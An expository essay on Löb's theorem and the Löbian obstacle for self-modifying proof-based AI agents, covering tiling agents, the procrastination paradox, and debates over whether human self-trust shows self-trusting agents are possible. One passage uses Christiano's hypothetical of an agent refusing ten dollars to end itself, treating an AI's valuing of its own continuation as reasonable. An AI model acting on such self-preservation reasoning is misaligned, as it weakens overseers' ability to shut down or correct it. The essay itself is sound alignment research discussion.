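# Human reasoners as evidence that self-trusting agents are possible

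## Löb's theorem and the problem of an agent trusting itself

A self-trusting agent relies on conclusions that it, or a successor with the same design, has yet to reach. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits such trust. It concerns formal theories, which are sets of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer could check. The theorem implies that no consistent formal theory of ordinary strength can prove, for every sentence, that if the theory proves the sentence, then the sentence is true. Since the early 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers have studied what this means for an agent that acts only on proofs and may rewrite itself or build another agent. Such an agent seems unable to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Some researchers infer that there must be a way around this obstacle, because mathematicians appear to trust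 their own and their colleagues' future reasoning all the time.

Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In an introduction reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that Löb's theorem, an old result in pure logic, interests people who study machines because it isolates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to count its own output among the facts about the world.

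### What a theory can express about its own proofs

The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms govern zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property the language of PA can express. A program can still check whether a given sentence belongs to the family, so PA counts as a formal theory. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is a much stronger theory and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

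PA is about numbers, while proofs are strings of symbols. In 1931 Kurt Gödel connected the two by giving every formula and every proof a code number. "The number p codes a proof of the formula with code number q" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which a machine can check and PA can express. So for any sentence φ there is another sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, which states that some number codes a proof of φ. This differs from "PA proves φ", which is a claim made about PA from outside, because □φ is a sentence in the language of PA that PA may or may not prove.

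A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, a theory can express its own consistency as the sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of ⊥"). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove this sentence about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns derivation within one particular system, and that for many theories mathematicians have acceptable consistency proofs that use other means. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including the sentence that expresses its consistency.

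A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. Suppose PA is consistent and we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The new theory is also consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, so an agent reasoning in this theory would believe something untrue without ever contradicting itself. Anyone who means to act on a theory's theorems therefore needs the theory to be sound.

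Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so a theory of arithmetic cannot state its own soundness in one sentence. The usual substitute is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle, which is the infinite list of statements □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), one for each sentence φ. If PA is sound, every statement on its list is true, but PA cannot prove them all.

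### Löb's theorem and its proof

It proves hardly any. The question that led there came from Leon Henkin, who in 1952 asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability and shown that PA cannot prove it. What happens in the opposite case was unclear. Löb's answer three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was that PA does prove Henkin's sentence, and the reason was much more general than the question:

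> **Löb's theorem.** If a theory T of ordinary strength proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

So T proves an instance of its soundness schema only when T already proves the sentence in question, which makes the instance redundant. For example, if PA does not settle an arithmetical conjecture, it also cannot prove the conditional "if PA proves this conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

"Ordinary strength" means that T has computably recognisable axioms, has enough arithmetic to code its own proofs, and satisfies three conditions on □, known as the provability conditions:

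- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can check that it is one.
- **P2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them and add ψ as a last line. T can verify that this always works.
- **P3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the fact behind P1, carried out inside T: if something is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

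The theorem depends on these conditions. J. Barkley Rosser devised a different provability formula, which counts a proof only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, this formula picks out the same theorems as the standard one, but it lets the theory prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency. However, Rosser's formula does not satisfy all three conditions, and few logicians would accept that the sentence really expresses consistency.

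The proof of Löb's theorem is modeled on Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that *if* S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument fails in ordinary mathematics because a theory like PA cannot define "true". But it can define "provable", and the argument works with that word instead if T can prove one additional step. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out the proof in twelve lines. T proves every line below.

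1. S ↔ (□S → φ). Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that some sentence S is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ".
2. S → (□S → φ). This is the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)). T has just proved line 2, so by P1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □S → □(□S → φ). P2 distributes the box over the first arrow: a proof of S would yield a proof of "if S is provable, then φ".
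5. □S → (□□S → □φ). P2 again, this time over the inner arrow.
6. □S → □□S. This is P3.
7. □S → □φ. Lines 5 and 6 together: if S is provable, so is φ.
8. □φ → φ. Here is the assumption of the theorem, the one item of the soundness schema that T was supposed to prove.
9. □S → φ. From lines 7 and 8.
10. S. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves the left-hand side.
11. □S. By P1 from line 10.
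12. φ. From lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses trust only at line 8. Without that line, the argument shows only that if S is provable, then φ is provable, which is harmless. Line 8 lets T infer φ from the provability of φ, and assuming this for φ alone is enough to make φ a theorem.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. The consistency sentence ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the instance of the soundness schema for ⊥. If T proves it, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. A theory that proved its whole soundness schema would therefore be inconsistent.

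### A parent that must approve its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a problem about agents. Participants in MIRI workshops worked on it in November 2012 and April 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes "tiling agents", which approve the building of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles across a floor. An agent that keeps improving its own program would need something like this property, or its goals might not survive the first rewrite.

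Their model is spare. There is a goal G, a statement about the world that the agent is to make true. The parent reasons in a formal theory T₁ and follows one rule: perform an action b only after finding a proof in T₁ that if b is performed, G holds. One of its possible actions is to build a successor, which follows the same rule with a theory T₀. Before building it, the parent has to prove in T₁ that doing so achieves G. The parent will not know in advance what the successor is going to do (the successor may see things the parent has not seen, or think for longer), so the proof has to cover every action the successor might take. The natural argument runs:

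1. If the successor performs b, then it has found a proof in T₀ that b achieves G. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's program.
2. So for whatever b the successor performs, "b achieves G" is provable in T₀.
3. So b achieves G.
4. The successor performs b, and so G holds.

The argument depends on the step from line 2 to line 3. Line 2 has the form □₀φ, meaning that φ is provable in T₀, whereas line 3 is φ itself, a fact about the world. To make this step, T₁ must prove □₀φ → φ for every φ of the form "b achieves G", and these implications are instances of the soundness schema for T₀.

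If the parent and successor use the same theory T, the parent needs T to prove instances of T's own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it already proves "b achieves G" for every b that the argument covers, including disastrous actions. A reasonable theory does not prove that, so line 3 fails and the parent cannot approve a copy of itself.

The parent's designers had no such trouble. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point this out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using a variant of the model. Their agent has a default action, which might be to do nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. We think this design is safe because we believe that T is sound, so a proof that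 the suggestion is no worse means that it is no worse. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to justify a successor by the same argument, but the agent can't make that argument within T. Assuming the schema for T's own proofs would allow the argument, but by Löb's theorem T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default.

The problem arises even in a small example. The goal is for two registers to hold numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. Suppose the parent has put 2 in the first register and wants to leave the second to a successor. The successor will write a number n only if it finds a proof in PA that 2 + n = 8 and 2 × n = 12. The parent also reasons in PA. Setting aside whether the successor will write anything, the parent must prove that any number the successor writes will meet the goal.

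The case n = 6 is not a problem, since PA proves both equations outright. The problem arises with wrong answers, such as n = 5. The parent has to show that the successor will never write 5, which by this argument means showing that PA contains no proof of 2 + 5 = 8. Since PA proves that 2 + 5 is not 8, such a proof exists exactly if PA is inconsistent. The parent therefore has to prove in PA that PA is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So although the parent can do the sum itself, it cannot rule out that an agent with the same arithmetic will find a "proof" of a different answer.

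In a case this simple, the parent could instead run the successor's search step by step, see that it ends in 6, and prove that it does. But then the parent has already done the successor's thinking and has little reason to build one. The method also fails when the successor will act on observations that the parent cannot foresee, or will do more computation than the parent can.

Giving the parent a stronger theory does work. If the parent reasons in PA plus the soundness schema for PA, while the successor reasons in PA alone, the parent can prove that PA never yields 2 + 5 = 8, and more generally that whatever the successor proves is true. It therefore approves the successor. But the successor, which has only PA, cannot approve a successor of its own that reasons in PA.

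The loss is no accident of the example. Suppose T₁ proves the soundness schema for T₀, and suppose that T₀ is at least as strong as T₁ and that T₁ can prove this too. Then T₁ can argue that anything provable in T₁ is provable in T₀, and that anything provable in T₀ is true. Put together, those give T₁ its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem T₁ is inconsistent. A consistent parent that uses this argument can therefore approve only a successor whose theory lacks something that its own theory has. This is the Löbian obstacle: a proof-based agent can approve only successors whose theory is weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the cost with a stack of theories that starts at ZFC, each one adding the soundness schema for the one below. An agent that begins at the seventh level above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times, and after that it is stuck. (Logicians have studied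 what ever stronger theories of this sort can and cannot achieve, and some cleverer sequences avoid running out.)

### Too much trust

A theory T can include its own soundness schema as an axiom, because the diagonal lemma allows a theory's axioms to refer to that same theory, but the resulting theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem without formal logic in a story called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

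The story needs only an agent that accepts its later self's conclusions without reservation, when the later self's only ground for them is trust in a still later self. It does not depend on PA or ZFC. An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button, because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are true and so cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC, and conclude that any cure for the obstacle must be checked to see whether it brings the paradox back. That seems right, and it is a useful warning about humans too, because showing that people trust their future reasoning does not show that they trust it in a way that would be safe to copy.

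Fallenstein and Soares concede the obvious objection that no real agent decides everything by formal proof. They defend the model by arguing that logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that an agent about to rewrite itself would want very high confidence in the code. They also predict similar difficulties in frameworks without proofs. The argument about source code is fair within limits. Whether the prediction is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means.

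### Three senses of self-trust

*Asserted self-trust* is stating, as a general belief, that all one's own conclusions are true. Its formal counterpart is a theory that proves its own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem rules out for every consistent theory of ordinary strength. The belief has to be general because single instances can be trivial. PA proves □φ → φ whenever φ is one of its theorems, simply because it proves φ. In the same way, a mathematician who believes each theorem in a finished paper can add "and if I proved it, it is true" to each one without committing to anything new. The parent needs a belief about conclusions that nobody has reached yet, including any false ones. A mathematician would assert self-trust only by holding that everything they will ever regard as proved is true.

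*Practical self-trust* is relying on one's own conclusions in thought and action, whether or not one asserts that they are all true. The agents in the model have it by construction, because they act when they find a proof, without first consulting a soundness schema. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that an agent that applies a logic with confidence must already believe, from outside the logic, that it is sound, and that this belief extends to other agents' proofs. That may be right, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent cannot use such a belief, because its rule for acting requires a theorem of T₁. An agent could have complete practical self-trust in its present proofs and still be unable to approve a successor. A mathematician's building on last year's lemma is good evidence of practical self-trust, but it leaves open whether the mathematician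 would assert anything general about the truth of their conclusions.

*Graded self-trust* is treating one's own present or future conclusions as strong but defeasible evidence. Someone might be 95 per cent confident of a lemma because they remember checking it, and drop to 40 per cent when a colleague reports a gap. Löb's theorem does not directly apply to this, because it concerns proofs of "if φ is provable, then φ" rather than statements like "if I come to believe φ, then φ is very probably true". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong made this observation about probabilistic agents in 2013. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors of their own design. The paper sketches some first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

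The theorem therefore leaves room for graded self-trust, but this may help less than it seems to. Paul Christiano and colleagues had earlier designed a system that replaced proofs with probabilities to get around the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares note that this system turned out to fall into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

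## The argument from human self-trust

People seem to do every day what the parent in the tiling model cannot. A mathematician who sets aside a year for a hard problem expects that whatever they prove in that year will be true, although they cannot say now what it will be. A department that hires a number theorist expects the same of somebody else's reasoning. Neither begins by proving that the reasoning is sound. And if people are physical systems, a program could in principle do what they do. Written out, the argument runs:

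1. People trust their own future reasoning and that of their colleagues.
2. This trust is largely warranted.
3. People are computable, meaning that a computer program could in principle reproduce the reasoning that goes on in a human brain.
4. So some computable agent has warranted self-trust.
5. So the Löbian obstacle comes from the formal model of an agent and is not a limit on self-trusting agents in general.

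The step to line 4 is hard to fault as long as "trust" keeps one meaning. The step from line 4 to line 5 needs the unlisted assumption that people have the kind of trust the parent lacked, a guarantee that whatever its successor proves is true. If people have only some weaker trust in themselves, line 4 may still be true, but it is irrelevant to the obstacle, because Löb's theorem never ruled out the weaker trust.

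The researchers who argued about the human case took premise 3 for granted. Someone could reverse the argument and conclude that people are not machines, because people trust themselves and no machine can. But that version depends even more heavily on the unlisted assumption, since a machine could have the weaker trust too.

### One observation, three conclusions

In the third footnote of their paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that a Gödelian difficulty must apply to humans as much as to machines, and that if humans have some way around it, a designer could use the same method in a machine. This claim is more cautious than the numbered argument because it leaves open whether humans do get around the difficulty. If they do not, they have the same limit as the parent, and their apparent self-trust is either mistaken or not really self-trust.

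Others have drawn a third conclusion, that the obstacle does not matter in practice. Humans manage without a theory of self-trust, so machines that reason about as well as humans presumably will too. People who hold this view agree with those who want to find the method that self-trusting agents are possible, but the two groups disagree about whether such agents will appear without anyone understanding how they work.

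### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI and program verification, argued in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013) that the obstacle from Löb's theorem was unimportant. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, had listed work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, much of it Christiano's, among discoveries that could have come decades earlier. Steinhardt thought that MIRI had oversold this work. The usual reason for doing it was that Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour. Steinhardt replied that humans predict their own future behaviour despite the theorem, and that no argument Steinhardt had seen showed why AI should be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, Steinhardt added. No general method can decide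 such facts for every program, but the undecidable cases rarely come up.

The parent, however, failed to show that its successor's proofs could be relied on, which is not quite the same as failing to predict its own behaviour. A person can predict that they will miss a deadline without holding any view on whether their reasoning is correct.

Christiano addressed this gap by replying that, whether or not self-prediction is hard, nobody yet understands a formal framework that captures reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Christiano thought the record so far gave grounds for optimism that a natural framework for human reasoning exists, and that if it does, it contains something interesting that we do not understand. Christiano also suspected Steinhardt of inferring that X is not an important problem because humans can do X. Steinhardt agreed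 that this would be a bad argument but said that it was not the intended one. Steinhardt's point was that human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that they are an odd place to start. That is a better objection, but it concerns the choice of research topics and does not affect the numbered argument.

Another critic that year put the argument in evolutionary terms. Natural and cultural evolution produced agents that are not hindered by Löbian problems, so by analogy ordinary AI development will produce such agents without special precautions. Christiano answered that evolution also produced people who reason well without any formal system of deduction, so by the same analogy there was no need to formalise logic. The critic fairly replied that the analogy supports only the prediction that developers will overcome the problem, not that they will do so the way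 humans do or without formal work. But in that form the argument only predicts what AI developers will achieve and doesn't explain how humans avoid the problem.

Christiano illustrated what is at stake by imagining that someone offers an agent ten dollars to kill itself. To refuse for a good reason, the agent has to believe that its continued existence is worth more than the money, and therefore that its later decisions will tend to be good. People refuse such an offer easily, so they evidently have some general confidence in their future decisions. But expecting one's decisions to be good on the whole is much weaker than believing that all of one's conclusions will be true.

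### How much confidence ordinary reasoning can give

Fallenstein, whom Muehlhauser had interviewed that August in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), also answered Steinhardt and conceded more than Christiano had. Fallenstein thought that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, except when a person writes out formal proofs in one fixed system and has a computer check them.

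But Fallenstein doubted that ordinary reasoning is good enough for the parent's task. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes if a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to make itself superintelligent while keeping its values, through billions of mostly small changes (Christiano later argued that the number was closer to "tens"). In the first, the emulation ends up with very different values or stops working. In the second, it thinks hard about how much confidence each change requires, finds that it cannot reach that level, and gives up on making so many. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes, but relying on it brings back the obstacle.

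If Fallenstein is right, premise 2 holds for what people now do but fails for what the parent has to do. Mathematicians would be justified in trusting their reasoning when they prove a lemma, but not when they rewrite the mind that proves it. No experiment can settle this yet. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader said the problem has little bearing on humans because they barely modify themselves, and another answered that any agent which takes in information is modifying itself all the time. Both remarks have some merit. A student who takes a statistics course comes out reasoning differently, and approved of the change in advance. But the change was modest, and teachers and colleagues were around to notice if it went badly.

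Fallenstein replied to Steinhardt's other fact, about program analysis, by saying that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. As a safeguard, Steinhardt suggested letting the AI change its code only when the change comes with a proof that it is safe. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work starts from this design, and inferred that Steinhardt expected it to work because a change that is proved safe must be safe. This reasoning assumes that the proof system is sound, which the AI in the proposal cannot prove about its own system. Steinhardt was not convinced that this was the reasoning involved. If Fallenstein was right, though, the exchange is a small example of the trust in premise 1, since Steinhardt was relying on proofs that nobody had yet written, without stating any principle about them.

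Steinhardt also proposed that the AI choose successors that are easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, write a simplified model that includes every possible transition between them, and check that model mechanically. Fallenstein answered that such methods cannot cover a long line of successors. The people who build the first AI cannot examine the millionth, because it will work on principles they do not understand. They can only argue that it will be safe because its predecessor builds only safe successors, and so on back to the first AI. The first AI is not much cleverer than they are, so it has to be able to argue in the same way.

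Towards the end, Fallenstein guessed at the source of their disagreement. Steinhardt might accept that human reasoning could not safely modify itself, but take its existence to suggest that some other form of reasoning, more like a human's than like formal logic, escapes Löb's theorem and is safe enough. Steinhardt called this essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it. The guess clarifies the dispute but weakens the argument a good deal. The numbered version treats humans as an example of the agent in question, but here they are not safe enough to be one, so they only hint that such an agent exists.

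### The reviews of 2016

The human case came up again when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers and results. One of them, a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem prover, concerned reasoners that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed the paper, and Open Philanthropy published both reviews without naming the reviewers.

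One adviser doubted that the obstacle was important, but conceded that nobody who had engaged seriously with the argument would call the case open-and-shut. The adviser thought self-reference is probably not a problem for a reasoner that uses probabilities and judges its own reliability on the kinds of evidence humans use. The adviser based this view on their own detailed analysis, which the review does not include. Steinhardt was one of the four advisers, so the review is not clearly a second, independent opinion.

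In his response, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, agreed with most of what the adviser had written and gave as a reason that humans manage to "more-or-less trust themselves most of the time". Self-trust qualified in these two ways is graded, and an agent that has it is not a counterexample to Löb's theorem.

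Soares nevertheless concluded that the research should continue, because one of its aims was to turn intuitions like this one into mathematics. Soares and the adviser agreed about humans and largely agreed about probabilistic reasoners, but disagreed about what to do. Soares attributed most of this difference to two other disagreements, one of which was about how hard it is to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

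The other adviser expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it is useful but do not fundamentally work by proving theorems. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates something that would not work, the heuristic probably won't work too well either. He also said that diagonalisation, the self-referential construction behind Gödel's and Löb's theorems, is not specific to systems based on logic. He is right about diagonalisation, but humans are heuristic reasoners too, and by Soares's own account they mostly get by. To defend the reply, someone would have to explain which failures of self-reference humans suffer from, which they avoid, and why.

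Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It tentatively judged that this line of research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other work it might fund. A person could share that judgment about the research's value and still accept the whole argument from human self-trust.

### Trust from experience, and trust from evolution

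Christiano, who in 2013 had treated the human case as a reason to look for a framework, later moved closer to the sceptics. The first adviser endorsed the resulting essay, which survives as Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. In it Christiano denies that humans have any "axiomatic" self-trust. So far as people trust themselves, they do so because they have observed their own trustworthiness. (Whether such a record can justify the trust is a separate question.)

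Christiano compares self-trust to trusting a wise peer, whose opinion is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, that other considerations can overturn. Suppose someone learns that they give a statement a probability of 49 per cent and, at the same time, that the statement is true. They can start believing it while still trusting their own judgment, because the new information makes the old judgment irrelevant.

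On this view, an agent needs no special principle to approve a successor. It can estimate how good it would be for a certain successor to exist just as it estimates other quantities, and if it estimates as well as humans do, it will not predictably get the answer too high or too low. This is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that the agent can judge successors as well as a human would, and we still do not know how humans acquire that ability. Christiano acknowledges this in the Arbital essay, where he says it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy or what that knowledge consists of.

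Fallenstein replied in a post called *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* and accepted much of Christiano's plan, provided that someone could first build the right agent. Fallenstein still worried that an AI that reasons as well as smart people on every problem we can test might not do so on problems unlike those in the tests. Yudkowsky had at first been more hopeful, according to Fallenstein, and expected that if an AI proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians found the proofs correct and insightful, it would keep its goals intact through an explosive series of self-improvements. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems does not exercise every kind of reasoning the AI would need. The same objection applies to premise 2 when its evidence is a mathematician's record of theorems.

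Fallenstein then considered whether the human case could be reassuring. Evolution did not select people for their talent at mathematical philosophy, so the talent must be a by-product of general intelligence, and one might expect most generally intelligent systems to have it. Fallenstein answered that natural selection is still far better than human engineers at making robust things. For example, animals live in cities, and trees survive holes in their trunks. Much evidence suggests that people do something reasonable in very unfamiliar surroundings, but this may be because selection made their reasoning robust. If so, an artificial system of equal intelligence might lack that robustness.

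This point does not undermine lines 1 to 4, because if selection made humans into robust self-trusting reasoners, then such reasoners exist. One example is enough to show that a solution exists. The point does weaken the inference from humans to AI turning out the same way by default, which people who dismiss the obstacle have to make. Fallenstein offers the point as a possibility, and the supporting cases are not closely related to mathematics. It is not obvious that selection had much opportunity to act on how people reason about their own reasoning.

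### Where people differ from the parent

Unlike the parent, people do not act only on proofs. The department that hires a number theorist reads some papers and checks references. This difference undermines the unlisted assumption that people have the kind of trust the parent lacked. People plainly have practical self-trust, but so does the parent. One could relax the parent's rule and let it approve successors as departments do. But departments sometimes make bad appointments, so this would give up the rule's main attraction, that a parent with a sound theory never approves a successor that will fail it.

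People also trust by degrees. This counts against premise 1 if "trust" there means asserted self-trust, which Soares's qualifications and Christiano's wise peer both suggest that people lack. With graded self-trust in its place, premise 1 is much more plausible, but line 4 then describes an agent that Löb's theorem did not forbid. Such an agent could still be worth studying, if only to learn whether humans avoid the procrastination paradox. (Anyone who has put off a job because they were sure to do it tomorrow may have doubts.)

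Premise 2 is doubtful if people are unsound. A reasoner can have complete asserted self-trust if it is allowed to be inconsistent. Suppose people held that everything they will ever regard as proved is true, and that their mathematical beliefs, including this one, formed a theory of ordinary strength. By Löb's theorem, those beliefs would be inconsistent. Humans would then face the same limit as the parent without having noticed it. Their trust might still serve them well, because people who find a contradiction look for the mistake instead of going on to believe everything. But they would not be warranted in trusting that *all* their conclusions are true.

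People's beliefs may not form a theory after all. The parent reasons in T₁ for as long as it exists, and somebody wrote down the axioms of T₁. Mathematicians, by contrast, adopt new axioms, abandon old beliefs and could not fully list either. If no formal theory describes a mathematician, Löb's theorem does not limit what the mathematician can believe about their own reasoning. Premises 1 to 3 would still hold and line 5 would be true, but designers would learn only that an agent without a fixed theory can trust itself. Premise 3 also weakens this response. If a person is computable, a program could in principle list everything that person would ever assert in given circumstances, and such a list is already close to being a formal theory.

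## Whether a mathematician's beliefs form a formal theory

If a program listed everything a person would ever assert, the list would nearly amount to a formal theory, to which Löb's theorem could apply. For any list of sentences that a program can produce, there is a formal theory, with axioms and rules a computer could check, whose theorems are the listed sentences and their logical consequences. But a real person's list is short, contains mistakes and depends on what happens to that person, so people who apply Gödel's and Löb's theorems to the mind start by replacing the person with an idealised mathematician.

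### The idealised mathematician

The idealised mathematician has unlimited time and draws every logical consequence of their beliefs. Koellner (2018) grants this assumption for the sake of argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, but points out that most logical truths contain more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. Real people draw few consequences and choose which ones to draw. A person can hold two conflicting beliefs for years without ever combining them, whereas the idealised mathematician would derive every sentence from them.

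The idealised mathematician also makes no slips. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, imagines a colleague who once said that 91 is prime and later said that it is not (it is 7 × 13). In a formal theory, those two statements together imply every other statement, including "4 is prime", but nobody would call the colleague inconsistent. In a reply to critics, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1996) defends the idealisation by arguing that mathematical errors are correctable and that what matters is what people can perceive in principle. This fairly separates ability from performance, but it does not explain how a mathematician tells a slip from a sound belief, which is much of what we want to know when we ask whether self-trust is warranted. It also assumes that the corrected beliefs would be consistent, although careful logicians have proposed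 systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

The last idealisation is that a mathematician has a fixed stock of methods. In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995), the computer scientist Daryl McCullough distinguishes three things that a theory of someone's reasoning might describe: their inherent ability to reason, a snapshot of their brain with everything they have learned so far, or the limit of all they could ever come to know. Inherent ability excludes what a mathematician learns from books and colleagues. A snapshot goes out of date when the mathematician learns something new. The limit may not exist, because what people come to accept depends on whom they meet and in what order. The same student might accept strong axioms of set theory in one department and reject them in another, and the two careers would produce different theories.

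So even if people are computable, a program for a brain yields a formal theory only once someone specifies the person's circumstances. Löb's theorem then applies to the person's beliefs at each moment, if they are consistent and closed under logic, but not to the person as those beliefs change. At forty, a mathematician can consistently hold that everything they believed at thirty was true. The parent in the tiling model instead needed a guarantee about conclusions that had not yet been reached.

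### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered what follows if the idealised mathematician does have a theory. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that this mathematician can prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose the theorems of some formal theory F are exactly the sentences in K. Then F is sound, so by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the true sentence that expresses its own consistency. The mathematician therefore cannot prove that sentence either, nor its negation, which is false. So either no formal theory matches the mathematician, or there are arithmetical questions that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

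Gödel believed that no formal theory matches the mind and that human reason can settle every mathematical question. But he thought he had established only that either no formal theory matches the mind or there are mathematical questions that human reason can't settle.

Gödel pointed out that people contradict themselves if they set out a system of axioms and rules, perceive with mathematical certainty that it is correct, and believe that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms. So if a theory F does match the mind, the mind can never know with mathematical certainty that all of F's theorems are true. Koellner calls such a theory "hidden".

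### Lucas, Penrose and Benacerraf

J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, wanted to prove the half of the disjunction that Gödel believed but had not proved, that no machine matches the human mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces his argument to a 1961 paper. Lucas argued that any consistent machine that proves theorems has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove but which he can see is true, so he can do something that the machine cannot. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and inferred that the physics of the brain must include something that no computer could simulate.

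The trouble is the claim that Lucas can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Anyone can see that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, but the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. Koellner shows how hard this can be with the theory that consists of PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. This theory is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, and nobody could have found out by introspection. No machine can tell, for every theory, whether it is consistent, so Lucas cannot assume that minds can do this in an argument that minds surpass machines.

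Lucas also could not declare each machine consistent as it comes along. In *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (Studia Semiotyczne, 2020), Stanisław Krajewski proves that anyone who applied Lucas's method systematically would be inconsistent. This could happen because some machines prove contradictions. Basic arithmetic is enough to verify that such a machine proves a contradiction, so a person who called it consistent would contradict arithmetic.

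In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas that a mathematician may be a machine without knowing which one. If so, some program produces exactly what the mathematician can prove. The program's Gödel sentence is true, but the mathematician cannot prove it because they do not know that the program is consistent. Lucas's argument shows at most that a mathematician could not know both that a certain program matches what they can prove and that the program is sound.

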